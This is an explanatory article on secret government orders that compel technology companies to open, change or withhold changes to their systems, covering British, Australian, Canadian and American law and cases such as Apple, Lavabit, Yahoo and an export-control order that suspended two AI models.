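# Secret government orders to technology companies to change or open their systems

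## What a secret compulsion order is and what it can demand

In 2025 the British Home Office reportedly ordered Apple to keep a way into its customers' encrypted cloud backups. The law behind the order forbade Apple to reveal the order's existence. In November 2026 a tribunal confirmed that Apple had received such an order, but its content remains secret for now (Stanciuc, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, 2026).

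Apple's order is an example of a compulsion order, a legally binding demand by a state that a company or person give access to a system, change it, or refrain from changing it. Telephone companies have had such duties for decades, because the police could hardly tap a line without their help. More recently, lawmakers have extended these duties to firms that write software, make phones or store data online. Australia did so in 2018, arguing that its older law covered only carriers. Britain passed its current law in 2016, and the United States and China have laws with similar purposes.

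The effect of such an order on the product's users depends on who can be ordered, who may be told, what happens to those who refuse, and whether the change can stay hidden. AI developers now face these questions too. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

### The six elements of an order

A compulsion order rests on a legal authority, is addressed to a particular recipient, requires an act, and needs approval. It also carries a penalty for refusing or an immunity for obeying. Many orders impose a non-disclosure duty, which is a legal ban on revealing that the order exists or what it says. The order to Apple was a British technical capability notice, which requires the recipient to build or keep a means of assisting the authorities. Australian law also has a technical capability notice, but it works differently.

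Section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* authorises the British notice. It lets the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary, give a notice that she considers necessary and proportionate to make sure a company can help when a warrant arrives. The notice obliges the company to be able to produce a customer's messages, but the police or intelligence services still need a warrant or other authorisation to obtain them. Sometimes the legal authority for an order is in doubt. The Commerce Department relied on export-control law for its order to Anthropic, and Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a legal commentary, calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export.

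An order under section 253 can be given to postal and telecommunications operators and anyone who proposes to become one, including companies abroad. The Australian law covers a broader range of companies, including software developers and device makers whose products people use, or are likely to use, in Australia, according to the Department of Home Affairs' guide to the scheme, *Industry assistance under Part 15 of the Telecommunications Act 1997*. Whether an AI developer can receive a particular order depends on definitions like these.

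A British notice must set out the steps a company has to take and a reasonable period for taking them. These can include removing "electronic protection", chiefly encryption, that the company or someone acting for it has applied. An order can also require concealment. The Australian department's examples include a provider deleting an audit log from a customer's device after a covert search, and a provider restoring a password it had temporarily changed. In these cases the provider has to do more than keep the order secret, because it must also remove traces that might have let the customer work out what happened.

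In Britain, a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve the order before it binds the company, and the Home Secretary must consult the company beforehand. In Australia, the Attorney-General needs the Communications Minister's agreement to issue a technical capability notice, and the company can ask a retired judge and a technical expert to review the proposal first.

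Under section 255 of Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, neither the company nor anyone who works for its business may disclose the existence or contents of a notice without the Secretary of State's permission, which she can give selectively. In a letter quoted by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the tribunal judges in Apple's case, two members of the US Congress wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the US Vice President and Attorney General but barred it from discussing the matter in further detail with Congress. The government's own silence comes instead from its policy to neither confirm nor deny that a particular secret measure exists. Some compulsion orders are not secret, and Anthropic announced the American order on the day it arrived.

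If a company refuses an order, the British government can ask a court for an injunction, and defying the injunction is contempt of court. In Australia, a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 47,619 penalty units, about A$10 million at the rate of A$210 a unit that the department's figures imply. A company that complies in good faith gets immunity from civil suits and from certain computer offences. It may well need this immunity, since some of the acts on the Australian list would otherwise expose it to claims from its customers.

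### Five kinds of demand

The acts that states require of technology companies fall into five kinds.

1. Hand over data already held. A cloud service gives investigators with a warrant a copy of one customer's account, in a format they can use.
2. Help with existing means. The cloud service changes the password on that account so that the investigators can log in.
3. Build a new means of access, or keep one that would otherwise disappear. A company that cannot read its customers' backups has to redesign the service so that it can.
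4. Refrain from a change, or delay it. A company that is about to introduce stronger encryption has to leave the old system running.
5. Withdraw or restrict a service. A developer has to stop offering a product, or stop offering it to some of its customers.

The examples of the copied account and the changed password come from the Australian guide. An Australian technical assistance notice can require a company to give help it already has the means to provide, such as changing a password.

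The order to Anthropic shows how a demand to restrict a service for some customers can cut it off for all of them. The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one named company that it needs an export licence for a given item. The letter, quoted in the Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required a licence before any "foreign person" anywhere received the models Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Its terms did not restrict American customers, but Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice and had to disable both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, eighteen days after the letter, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude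 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

### Encryption keys, and why access to one customer changes the product for all

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Whether a company can hand over readable data therefore depends on whether it holds the key. Under Apple's standard protection for cloud backups, Apple holds the key and can provide readable files in response to a valid legal request, as IBTimes UK explained in *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*. An optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, extends end-to-end encryption to backups, photos, notes and several other kinds of file. With end-to-end encryption, only the user's devices hold the keys, and not even Apple can open the files, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*. Apple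 can still hand over the encrypted files, but investigators will not be able to read them.

If a government wants readable files from that customer too, Apple cannot provide them with its existing systems. It would have to stop offering the setting, keep a copy of the keys, or change the software on the device so that it lets data out before encrypting it. People usually call such a hidden means of access a backdoor.

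A company cannot limit this access to suspects. The access has to exist before the warrant does, when nobody knows whom the warrant will name, and all customers run the same software and rely on the same design. The European Court of Human Rights considered the problem in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a case about the messaging service Telegram. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, it appeared to the court that decrypting Telegram's "secret chats" would mean weakening encryption for all users, including people who threaten no legitimate government interest.

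The little that is public about the first order to Apple is consistent with this. In August 2025 the tribunal adopted "assumed facts" so that lawyers could argue in public without anyone confirming the order. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that, under those assumptions, Apple had to "provide and maintain a capability to disclose categories of data" from its backup service, for iCloud users everywhere. A later order reportedly covers only British users, but even an order limited to one country would change the product for millions of people whom no one suspects of anything.

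Computer Weekly expected the government to reply that investigators still need a warrant for each target, and that the notice only preserves access they had before Apple introduced the stronger encryption. That reply is a fair answer to the fear of mass surveillance but a weaker one on security, because Apple can also open the files of customers nobody is investigating. A thief who breaks into Apple's systems, or another government with its own order, may be able to open them too. Australian law tries to limit this risk by barring notices that require a systemic weakness, meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. The Department of Home Affairs takes this to rule out any duty to build a decryption capability.

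An order to hold back a change also affects every customer, since all of them go without the better protection. It is harder to notice because the product looks the same. British law contains a version of this. A company that asks for a review of a notice need not comply with the disputed part in the meantime, but it may not change the services concerned in ways that would reduce its ability to assist.

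Section 258A of the Act, in *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, also provides for a milder notice, which requires a company to report certain planned changes in advance and to keep the requirement secret. In its *Policy statement on draft regulations for the notification of proposed changes* (2024), the Home Office wrote that this duty gives ministers no power to block a change. It added that a minister who wanted to intervene could use the other notices, so the advance warning gives the government time to prepare one. The Home Office also wrote that it would never stop a security patch.

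Withdrawing a service affects everyone too, but customers can see that it has gone. Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users in February 2025. As far as anyone outside knows, Apple did this in response to the order's demand for hidden access, and the order did not require it.

### Signed software updates

End-to-end encryption is only as trustworthy as the software that performs it. Anyone who can alter the messaging app on a phone can copy each message before the app encrypts it, without breaking the encryption.

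Developers usually protect updates from tampering by signing them. The developer keeps a private key and uses it to compute a signature, a number that depends on both the key and the exact content of the update. The phone holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. If someone has changed a single character of the update, or signed it with a different key, the check fails and the phone refuses to install it. An intelligence agency therefore cannot pass off its own version of a program as the developer's without the private key.

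The check confirms who issued the update and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the software does. If a state compels the developer to sign an altered version, phones will accept that version as genuine. The developer might send it to a single suspect, which is the closest thing to a backdoor for one person. But the developer would first need a way to send one customer different software from everyone else, and it could then use that method against any customer.

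### The parts of an AI model that a developer can change

Engineers could change an AI product in several places. The model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A large model has many billions of them. During training, a program has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the guess with what actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next guess, repeating this over an enormous quantity of text. Fine-tuning is a much shorter round of further training on chosen examples, which developers use to make a model follow instructions, refuse certain requests or adopt a certain manner. Unlike a conventional program, the weights contain no line that an engineer can read to see where access is granted or denied, and researchers can so far work out only part of what a given set of weights will make a model do.

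Two other parts sit outside the weights. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the developer, written in ordinary language, that the model receives before the user's text. A developer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, and users often do not see it. A safeguard classifier is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block or flag them. The Anthropic case centred on some kind of restriction. The Straits Times describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from doing cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic believed that the government acted because it had learned of a way around the block.

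Most people use AI models on the developer's servers or a cloud company's. A change to the weights, the system prompt or the classifier can therefore reach them without an update to their devices, so they have no signature to check and no file to compare with an earlier version. Models with published weights are the exception, because the developer cannot alter the copies that people have downloaded and run themselves.

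## British and Australian orders to build or keep a means of access

In both Britain and Australia, a technical capability notice requires a company to be able to help investigators, but they still need a separate warrant or authorisation to read anyone's messages. The two countries differ most over encryption. Britain can require a company to keep the ability to remove encryption it applied itself, where reasonably practicable. Australia forbids any notice that would make a company build a new means of decryption.

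### Which companies Britain can order

Most technology companies with British users probably count as telecommunications operators, the main group that can receive a British notice. Under section 261, in *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, the term covers anyone who offers a telecommunications service to people in the United Kingdom, or who controls or provides a telecommunication system that is partly in the country or controlled from it. A company whose system is entirely abroad also counts if another company uses it to serve people in Britain. A "system" is anything that exists to transmit communications by electrical or electromagnetic energy, and a "service" can consist of helping people create, manage or store communications.

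The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) calls these definitions intentionally broad. It lists web-based email, messaging apps and cloud services among the businesses they cover, and adds that hotels and airport lounges may qualify because they give guests internet access. A website counts only to the extent that it provides a telecommunications service, so an online marketplace may be an operator for its messaging feature only.

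Under the code, a company that serves fewer than 10,000 people will not receive a notice to build a capability for interception or hacking, though it may still have to carry out a warrant. The Home Office expects to give notices only to companies that have to act on warrants repeatedly.

Section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* now allows a notice to be given to one company to ensure that "another relevant operator" can help carry out a warrant. This matters when one company runs an app and another runs the systems the app depends on.

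### What a British capability notice can require

The Home Secretary has to choose the contents of a British technical capability notice from a list that Parliament has approved. For interception, the list is in *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*. A notice can require a company to be able to:

- intercept communications and hand them over within one working day of receiving a warrant, unless the notice allows longer;
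- send the material to an agreed point in close to real time, where reasonably practicable;
- intercept up to 1 in 10,000 of a service's British users at once, which would be 2,000 people for a service with 20 million;
- remove encryption that the company applied, or that someone applied on its behalf, where reasonably practicable, or let the investigators remove it;
- show an auditor that it intercepted only the communications described in the warrant.

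The company may also have to tell the Home Secretary about planned changes to its services and new services it is developing. It must do all this in a way that minimises the risk of unauthorised people learning of a warrant.

A corresponding list covers "equipment interference", the legal term for hacking a device or network. It includes modifying or developing any systems the company needs in order to help.

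The *Notices regime code of practice* explains that a notice requires a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption from its service when it receives a warrant, but does not itself require the company to remove it. What is reasonably practicable depends on the company, and the duty does not cover encryption that somebody else applied. If a customer encrypts a file with her own software before uploading it, the notice does not require the cloud company to decrypt it.

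End-to-end encryption is a harder case because it happens on the customer's device, using software the company wrote. Section 253 does not specify whether the company has "applied" the encryption in that situation. If it has, the next question is whether removing the encryption is reasonably practicable, which may depend on whether redesigning the product counts as a practicable step.

The separate warrant is an important safeguard, but it does not always name a suspect. A notice can support warrants under the bulk powers in Part 6 of the Act, and the interception list also applies to bulk interception. The government's expected reply in the Apple case, that investigators need a warrant for each target, therefore does not fully describe the power. The limit of 1 in 10,000 users at least caps the interception capacity a company must provide.

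### From consultation to approval

The process usually begins with informal talks, long before a notice is issued. Officials approach the company with staff from the intelligence agencies and the National Technical Assistance Centre, a government unit that advises on interception, and explain what the government may ask for. The formal consultation that follows must cover the design of the capability. A company that objects to the cost or feasibility is supposed to say so at this stage.

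The Home Secretary must then weigh the factors in section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*: the likely benefits, the number of users, the technical feasibility, the cost and any other effect on the company. If the notice concerns encryption, she must give particular attention to the feasibility and cost of removing it. The Act's general privacy duties also require her to consider whether less intrusive means would do, and to take into account the public interest in the security of telecommunication systems. Britain has no equivalent of Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses, so the Home Secretary weighs the security of other users against the benefits of the notice.

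The Secretary of State's decision goes to a Judicial Commissioner, who reviews whether the notice is necessary and the required conduct proportionate. Under section 254, the commissioner must apply the principles of judicial review, which means examining whether the decision was lawful and reasonable, not simply substituting his own. He must also take enough care to satisfy the privacy duties. The section gives the company no right to address the commissioner, so at this stage its objections reach him through the government's papers, if at all.

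A commissioner who refuses to approve an order must give written reasons. If the refusal came from anyone other than the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the oversight body, the Home Secretary can then ask him to decide. A refusal by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner is final.

Once approved, a notice lasts two years. The Home Secretary can renew it during the last thirty days with a commissioner's approval, and a variation that adds requirements starts a new two-year period. The government must contribute to the company's costs. Under section 249, the Home Secretary decides the amount, which can never be zero.

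### The freeze during a review

A company that receives a notice can refer all or part of it back to the Home Secretary under section 257. The referral suspends the disputed part, but since the 2024 amendments it also puts on hold any change to the services concerned that would have a "negative effect" on the company's ability to assist.

The Home Secretary must consult the Technical Advisory Board, which considers the technical demands and the cost to the company, and a Judicial Commissioner, who considers proportionality. The company can give evidence to both. After they report, the Home Secretary may revoke, vary or confirm the notice, but the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must approve a decision to vary or confirm it.

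*Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board)* (2025), a set of regulations, allows 180 days for the whole review. The Home Secretary normally has 30 of those days to decide once she has both reports. She can extend the 30 days in exceptional circumstances, but she needs the agreement of both the company and a Judicial Commissioner to extend the 180 days.

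Suppose a company plans to launch end-to-end encryption in March, but in February it receives a notice covering the service and asks for a review. If the encryption would reduce the company's ability to carry out warrants, the company cannot launch it until the review ends, perhaps in August, even if the Home Secretary then revokes the notice. Not asking for a review would not avoid the delay, because the company would then have to comply with the notice.

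The freeze in section 257 is worded broadly. It has no minimum threshold, whereas under the 2025 regulations companies must report a change in advance only if it would have a "material effect" on their ability to assist. ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, asked the government to limit the scope of "negative effect" in its *Comments to UK Home Office Codes of Practice Investigatory Powers Amendment Act* (2025). Under the code published that June, companies may carry out routine security patches during a review, but there is no general exception for minor effects.

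### Advance notice of changes

The 2024 amendments created the notification notice to give the government advance warning of changes. It has fewer safeguards than a capability notice. The Home Secretary must consult the company and consider the notice necessary and proportionate, but a Judicial Commissioner does not have to approve it, and the right to a review in section 257 does not apply.

The notice can go only to a company that has assisted with a warrant, authorisation or notice under the Act. The changes it covers can include closing a service, keeping data for a shorter time, or losing the ability to provide the content of communications. The code's example is a company that cuts its retention period from six months to seven days. Adding encryption to a service might also count. The notice does not cover repairs that leave the software's intended functions unchanged, or any change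 by an operator with 10,000 users or fewer.

A company has to report the change a reasonable time before making it. If the Home Secretary needs more information, she should ask for it within ten working days. To stop the change, she has to begin the process for a capability notice or a national security notice, which includes getting a Judicial Commissioner's approval.

### National security notices and companies abroad

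A national security notice under section 252 can require a company to take whatever steps the Home Secretary considers necessary in the interests of national security. These steps are not limited to an approved list of obligations, and the Home Office says in the code that it cannot set out the full range. Its examples are fairly modest: sending a communication by a particular route to make it more secure, keeping a pool of trusted staff to maintain sensitive services, or refraining from something the company might otherwise do.

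Under the Act, a Judicial Commissioner must also approve the notice, and its main purpose cannot be something that requires a warrant. If any step needs a warrant, the government must obtain one as well. Anything the notice requires of the company then becomes lawful "for all purposes".

Only operators in the United Kingdom can receive a national security notice. A British technical capability notice can go to companies abroad and demand action abroad, but the government has more limited power to enforce it there. Section 255 lets the Home Secretary bring civil proceedings against a foreign company if the notice concerns interception or communications data (information such as who contacted whom and when), but not if it concerns only equipment interference, or hacking. A foreign company may therefore have a legal duty to prepare to help with hacking, even though a British court cannot enforce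 that duty.

Foreign law may also forbid what a notice requires. The code directs the Home Secretary to take this into account and to work with the company to avoid the conflict, but it does not give the foreign law priority.

### Australia's request and two notices

Australia's scheme is in Part 15 of the Telecommunications Act 1997, a part Parliament added in 2018. Its first instrument is a voluntary request, and the other two are compulsory.

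| Instrument | Who gives it | May the company refuse? | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | An intelligence or law-enforcement agency | Yes | Help with existing means, or building new ones |
| Technical assistance notice | The domestic security service, ASIO, or a law-enforcement agency | No | Help with means the company already has |
| Australian technical capability notice | The Attorney-General, with the Communications Minister's agreement | No | Building a new means of helping |

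An agency does not need a judge's approval to issue an assistance notice, but a state police force needs the approval of the Australian Federal Police Commissioner. The issuer of either kind of notice must be satisfied that its demands are reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible. Before issuing a capability notice, the Attorney-General must normally give the company at least 28 days to respond to the proposal. If the company asks for the review by a retired judge and a technical expert, the Attorney-General must consider their report, but the reviewers cannot veto the notice as the British commissioners can.

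Under section 317E, a company can be required to provide technical information, install or test software, give access to a device or service, modify a service, or substitute one service for another. It can also be required to remove encryption that it applied, if it already has the means, and to conceal covert work by the authorities, though not by making false statements or acting dishonestly.

As in Britain, these requests and notices do not replace a warrant. Under section 317ZH, they have no effect to the extent that they cover anything that would require a warrant.

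### An Australian example, step by step

The Department of Home Affairs' examples of a changed password and a restored one, taken together, show how the stages fit.

Suppose federal police are investigating an offence serious enough for the scheme, generally one with a maximum sentence of at least three years. They first obtain a warrant for the data in the suspect's cloud account. They then send the provider a technical assistance request, and must tell it that compliance is voluntary. If the provider agrees, no compulsory order is issued.

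If the provider refuses, the police can use a technical assistance notice. The provider already has the means to help, because its support staff reset passwords every day. It changes the customer's password, the police copy what the warrant allows, and the provider restores the old password so that the customer does not notice. If she calls to ask why she could not log in for an hour, the provider is not allowed to tell her about the notice, but the power to require concealment does not extend to ordering the provider to invent a technical fault.

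The outcome changes if only the customer's devices hold the keys to her files. A new password might give the police access to the account but would leave the files unreadable. The provider cannot currently decrypt them, so an assistance notice cannot help, and the Attorney-General cannot use a capability notice to make the provider build a way to do so. The police would have to find another way to read the files, such as through her phone.

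### The dispute over "systemic weakness"

Section 317ZG bars a request or notice that would make a company build a systemic weakness into a form of electronic protection, or prevent it from repairing one. The ban expressly covers a new decryption capability and anything that would make systemic methods of encryption or authentication less effective.

The definition covers a weakness that affects "a whole class of technology" but excludes one introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person, even if that person has not been identified. A further provision prohibits acts likely to create a material risk that an unauthorised third party could access other people's otherwise secure information.

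Critics object that the Act does not say how large a "class" is. A flaw in every phone from one manufacturer might fall outside the definition if the class is all smartphones, but would plainly be systemic if the class is a single model running a single version of its software. The exception for a particular person might also allow an altered app for one suspect, even though the company could then send one to anyone. The provision on material risk seems the better protection because it concerns the danger to other people and does not depend on the size of a class, though someone must still judge how likely that danger is.

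In Australia, the agency that wants a company's help initially decides whether to issue an assistance notice. In 2020 James Renwick, who reviewed the country's security laws as the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, recommended that an independent tribunal approve the compulsory notices.

### How often Australia uses the scheme

Law-enforcement agencies made seven technical assistance requests between December 2018, when the scheme began, and June 2019, and eleven in 2019–20. Their annual figures record no compulsory notices of either kind in those periods. The Federal Police issued their first two compulsory notices, both technical assistance notices, in 2023–24.

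The early numbers are small and fit the government's account that the scheme works mainly by agreement. They do not show how freely the companies agreed, since a company that receives a request knows that a notice may follow. They also exclude the intelligence agencies, including ASIO, which can use all three instruments but omits the numbers from the public version of its annual report. The count of police requests is therefore a poor guide to how often the scheme is used for intelligence work, where one would expect the more ambitious technical demands.

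### The case for the powers and the critics' answer

Governments defend these powers by arguing that a warrant is of little use if the company cannot carry it out. Under the British code, a capability notice is meant to ensure that companies can act on a warrant "securely and quickly". When the minister presented the 2025 regulations to a Commons committee, he described the 2024 Act as a way to keep investigations of the most serious crimes effective (Hansard, 2025). Building an interception system takes time, which investigators of a planned attack may not have. This is a good argument for preparing in advance, but it is less helpful in deciding how much security other users should give up for the preparation.

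Industry has objected to the reach of the British law as well as its effect on products. techUK, the British technology trade association, warned in its *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill briefing* that the 2024 changes could infringe other countries' sovereignty and make Britain a less attractive place to offer technology services. ITIF asked for notification notices to be confined to changes that "demonstrably and significantly" affect lawful access, and for an assurance that the government would not unreasonably impede a company that wanted to close a service. The material-effect test in the 2025 regulations partly meets the first request.

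Privacy International argues in *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* that a British notice could require a company to send out false security updates. Neither section 252 nor section 253 mentions such updates, but the duty to develop systems that help with hacking is broad enough to make this reading plausible, and the open wording of a national security notice does not exclude it. The code's assurances about security patches protect genuine patches from delay but do not address false ones. Much would depend on whether a Judicial Commissioner thought such a notice proportionate, and the public would be unlikely to learn of the decision.

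### Canada's proposal

Canada has considered a similar power. Bill C-2, which its government introduced in June 2025, would let the Minister of Public Safety order providers of electronic services to develop and maintain means of access for the authorities, and would restrict what providers could reveal about the order. A provider would not have to comply if doing so would introduce a systemic vulnerability, an exception that is closer to Australian law than to British law. Privacy groups strongly opposed the proposal. In October 2025 the government moved many of the bill's border and immigration measures into a separate bill, C-12, which did not include the access powers.

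## How American law compels technical help

The United States has no general equivalent of a British or Australian technical capability notice. Congress has required only telephone and internet carriers to build and maintain a means of access for future warrants. For other companies, the government must rely on laws that require "assistance" with a particular search or surveillance programme, and the main disputes are about how much work it can demand as "assistance".

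The government uses ordinary warrants, subpoenas and the FBI's national security letters to obtain records a company already has. National security letters often come with a gag order. The Defense Production Act and export-control letters, such as the one to Anthropic, govern what a company produces or whom it supplies, so they are not surveillance powers.

### What carriers must build, and who decides the design

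The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) is the closest American law to a capability notice. It requires telecommunications carriers to be able to isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to the authorities once a court has authorised a wiretap. Congress passed it because the FBI feared that digital switching would make telephone lines impossible to tap. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates carriers, extended the duty to broadband providers and internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

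CALEA does not authorize law-enforcement agencies to require a "specific design" of equipment or services, or to stop a company from adopting a feature. A carrier has to decrypt a customer's communications only if it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. An American carrier can therefore introduce end-to-end encryption without breaching CALEA, whereas a British operator that has asked for a review of a notice may have to wait months to do so.

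The duty also does not apply to "information services", which include email, online storage and most messaging apps. It therefore does not cover Apple's cloud backups, the subject of the British order.

It is less clear whether CALEA's limit on dictating design applies when the government uses a different law. The text restricts only what CALEA authorises, so prosecutors have argued that their other powers are unaffected. Technology companies reply that Congress deliberately left them out of CALEA, and that a judge should not impose a duty that Congress declined to enact. This disagreement was central to one of Apple's cases in 2016.

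### The All Writs Act and the telephone company

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their work and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". A judge who has issued a search warrant can use the Act to make a third party help with the search.

In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court considered how far such an order can go. The FBI was investigating an illegal gambling business and had a court's permission to use pen registers, devices that record the numbers dialled from a telephone. The company gave the agents some information but refused to lend them the spare lines they needed to install the devices without alerting the suspects. By five votes to four, the Court held that a judge could order the company to help.

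The majority relied heavily on the facts of the case. The suspects were probably using the company's own network to commit the crime, which connected it to the case. The work took little effort, the FBI would pay for it, and the company already used pen registers to check bills and detect fraud. The agents had also searched for somewhere else to install the devices and found nowhere. Later courts usually reduce these considerations to three questions: how closely the company is connected with the case, how heavy the burden on it is, and whether the government needs its help.

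The order, like an Australian technical assistance notice, required the telephone company to do something it did regularly, so the Court did not have to decide whether a company could be made to invent something.

### Eavesdropping through a car

In 2003 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered an order to use a car safety system for eavesdropping. The system connected drivers to the staff of the company that sold it over a cellular link. If a car was stolen, the staff could open the link remotely and listen to what was happening inside. The FBI obtained orders requiring the company to do this with a suspect's car so that agents could hear the conversations in it.

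The orders relied on the federal wiretap law, which has its own assistance clause. The government must first show a judge probable cause that the wiretap will yield evidence of a serious crime, and that other methods have failed or are unlikely to work. If the judge approves the wiretap, the company must help, but with "a minimum of interference" with the customer's service. While the FBI was listening, the driver could not use the system normally, and the company could not respond properly if he pressed the emergency button.

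The court accepted that the wiretap law covered the company, but ruled two to one that the order went too far because disabling a service is more than minimal interference. This reasoning helps a company only if the surveillance disrupts its service. If the engineers had found a way to let agents listen while the emergency button still worked, the objection would have largely disappeared.

### Apple's two cases in 2016

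In February 2016 Sheri Pym, a magistrate judge in California, ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it made the user wait between guesses. The order required Apple to supply software that would remove these obstacles and let agents try passcodes by computer. An iPhone accepts only system software that Apple has signed, so the FBI needed Apple to sign the software as well as write it.

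The government argued that this was a modest burden for a company of Apple's size, and that Apple could limit the software to this one phone. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. It also warned that prosecutors would ask for the tool again once it existed, and claimed that being forced to write code violated its freedom of speech. The courts never resolved these arguments, because an outside party showed the FBI another way into the phone and the government dropped the case in March.

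James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, did rule on a similar request that February, in a drug case, and refused to order Apple to help. The government was asking for less here, because the phone ran an older operating system and Apple could extract data from it without writing new software. By the government's count, Apple had already given this kind of help about 70 times.

Orenstein's main reason rested on the All Writs Act's phrase "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". The government read it to allow any order that Congress had not prohibited. Orenstein objected that a court could then give investigators a power that Congress had considered and decided not to grant. CALEA did not require companies like Apple to provide this kind of help, and years of debate about extending it had produced no new law. In his view, the All Writs Act lets courts fill gaps in their procedures,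 but not settle a policy question that Congress has left open.

Orenstein also thought the request failed the 1977 test. Apple had only made a phone that a drug dealer later used, so its connection to the crime was much weaker than that of a telephone company carrying gamblers' calls. Defeating its own security was not part of Apple's normal business, and he counted the harm to its reputation for protecting customers as a burden. He was also not convinced that the government needed Apple's help, since investigators in another Brooklyn case had described a tool that could get past an iPhone's passcode.

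The government took the dispute to a district judge but withdrew in April, after someone gave it the passcode. Orenstein's argument about the role of Congress is strong, but a magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and other judges had granted such orders before. The two cases therefore left the law largely unchanged.

### Lavabit's encryption keys

Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users, had faced a different demand in 2013. The FBI wanted to know whom one user was writing to and when. A redaction error in the court papers later revealed that the user was Edward Snowden, who had just leaked documents about American surveillance. The FBI had a pen-register order, the modern form of the order in the telephone case. To get one, a prosecutor needs only to certify that the information is relevant to an investigation, and the provider must then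 give "technical assistance".

When Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, did not cooperate, the government obtained a warrant for the private keys that protected every Lavabit user's connections. With those keys, the FBI could decrypt the traffic and pick out Snowden's data. Prosecutors promised that a filter would discard everyone else's data.

Levison offered to write code for $2,000 that would record the data for that one account. The government declined because it wanted the data in real time and did not want to depend on him. A judge ordered him to hand over the keys. Levison first supplied them on paper, in type too small to read, and the judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced usable files. He handed them over two days later and then closed the service.

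The federal appeals court in Virginia upheld the penalty in 2014, mainly because Levison had not properly raised his objections in the lower court. It did not decide whether the pen-register law lets the government demand encryption keys that protect all of a service's users.

Lavabit exposed all its customers by handing over something it already had, whereas writing new code would have exposed only one. So a rule that requires companies to hand over what they already have, but not to build anything new, would not always protect other users.

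### How a Section 702 directive works

Since 2008, intelligence agencies have had a more powerful tool in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which let them collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Congress allowed Section 702 to lapse in June 2026, but directives already in force remain binding.

The process starts when the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, commonly called the FISA Court, which meets in secret. According to the text of the law in govinfo's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, the certification must include rules for choosing targets and handling Americans' data, and must affirm that foreign intelligence is a significant purpose of the collection. It does not have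 to identify the facilities or premises involved, and the government does not have to show the court probable cause against each target.

If the court approves, the two officials can authorise collection for up to a year. In an emergency they can start collecting first and submit the certification within seven days. They then send each provider they need a Section 702 directive, a written order to help with the collection. The court does not have to approve each directive beforehand. The agencies identify their targets to the provider by "selectors", such as email addresses and telephone numbers, and can add more during the year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

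Under Section 702, the provider must immediately supply "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection and protect the secrecy of the operation. The government pays it at the prevailing rate. The wording leaves unclear how much engineering work "assistance" can include. In the text published by govinfo, a neighbouring part of the statute, on lawsuits against providers, defines the word to include information, facilities "or another form of assistance". That definition does not govern Section 702, and applying it would hardly narrow the term.

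Section 702 also requires minimal interference, the requirement on which the FBI lost the car case. But this requirement protects only the services the provider gives the target. If new software made a product less secure for other customers while the target's service ran normally, the requirement would not obviously help those customers.

### Yahoo's challenge in 2007–08

A provider can ask the FISA Court to set aside or modify a directive. If the petition is not frivolous, the judge has 30 days to rule. If the provider refuses to comply, the government can ask the court to compel it, and disobeying that order is contempt of court.

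Yahoo used these secret proceedings to contest directives it received in 2007 under the Protect America Act, a temporary predecessor of Section 702. It argued that the surveillance violated the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The temporary law expired in February 2008, before the court ruled. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the court held that directives issued before the law expired were still valid and that it could enforce them.

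The court ordered Yahoo to comply in April 2008. When Yahoo tried to delay compliance during its appeal, the government proposed a fine of $250,000 a day that would double every week. Four weeks of refusal would have cost about $26 million. Yahoo began to comply in May and lost its appeal in August, when the higher surveillance court held that this kind of foreign-intelligence collection did not require a warrant.

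That court published a redacted decision in January 2009. Other companies could read that a provider had fought a directive and lost, but the decision did not name Yahoo or disclose the proposed fines. The public learned the company's name in 2013 and learned of the proposed fines in 2014.

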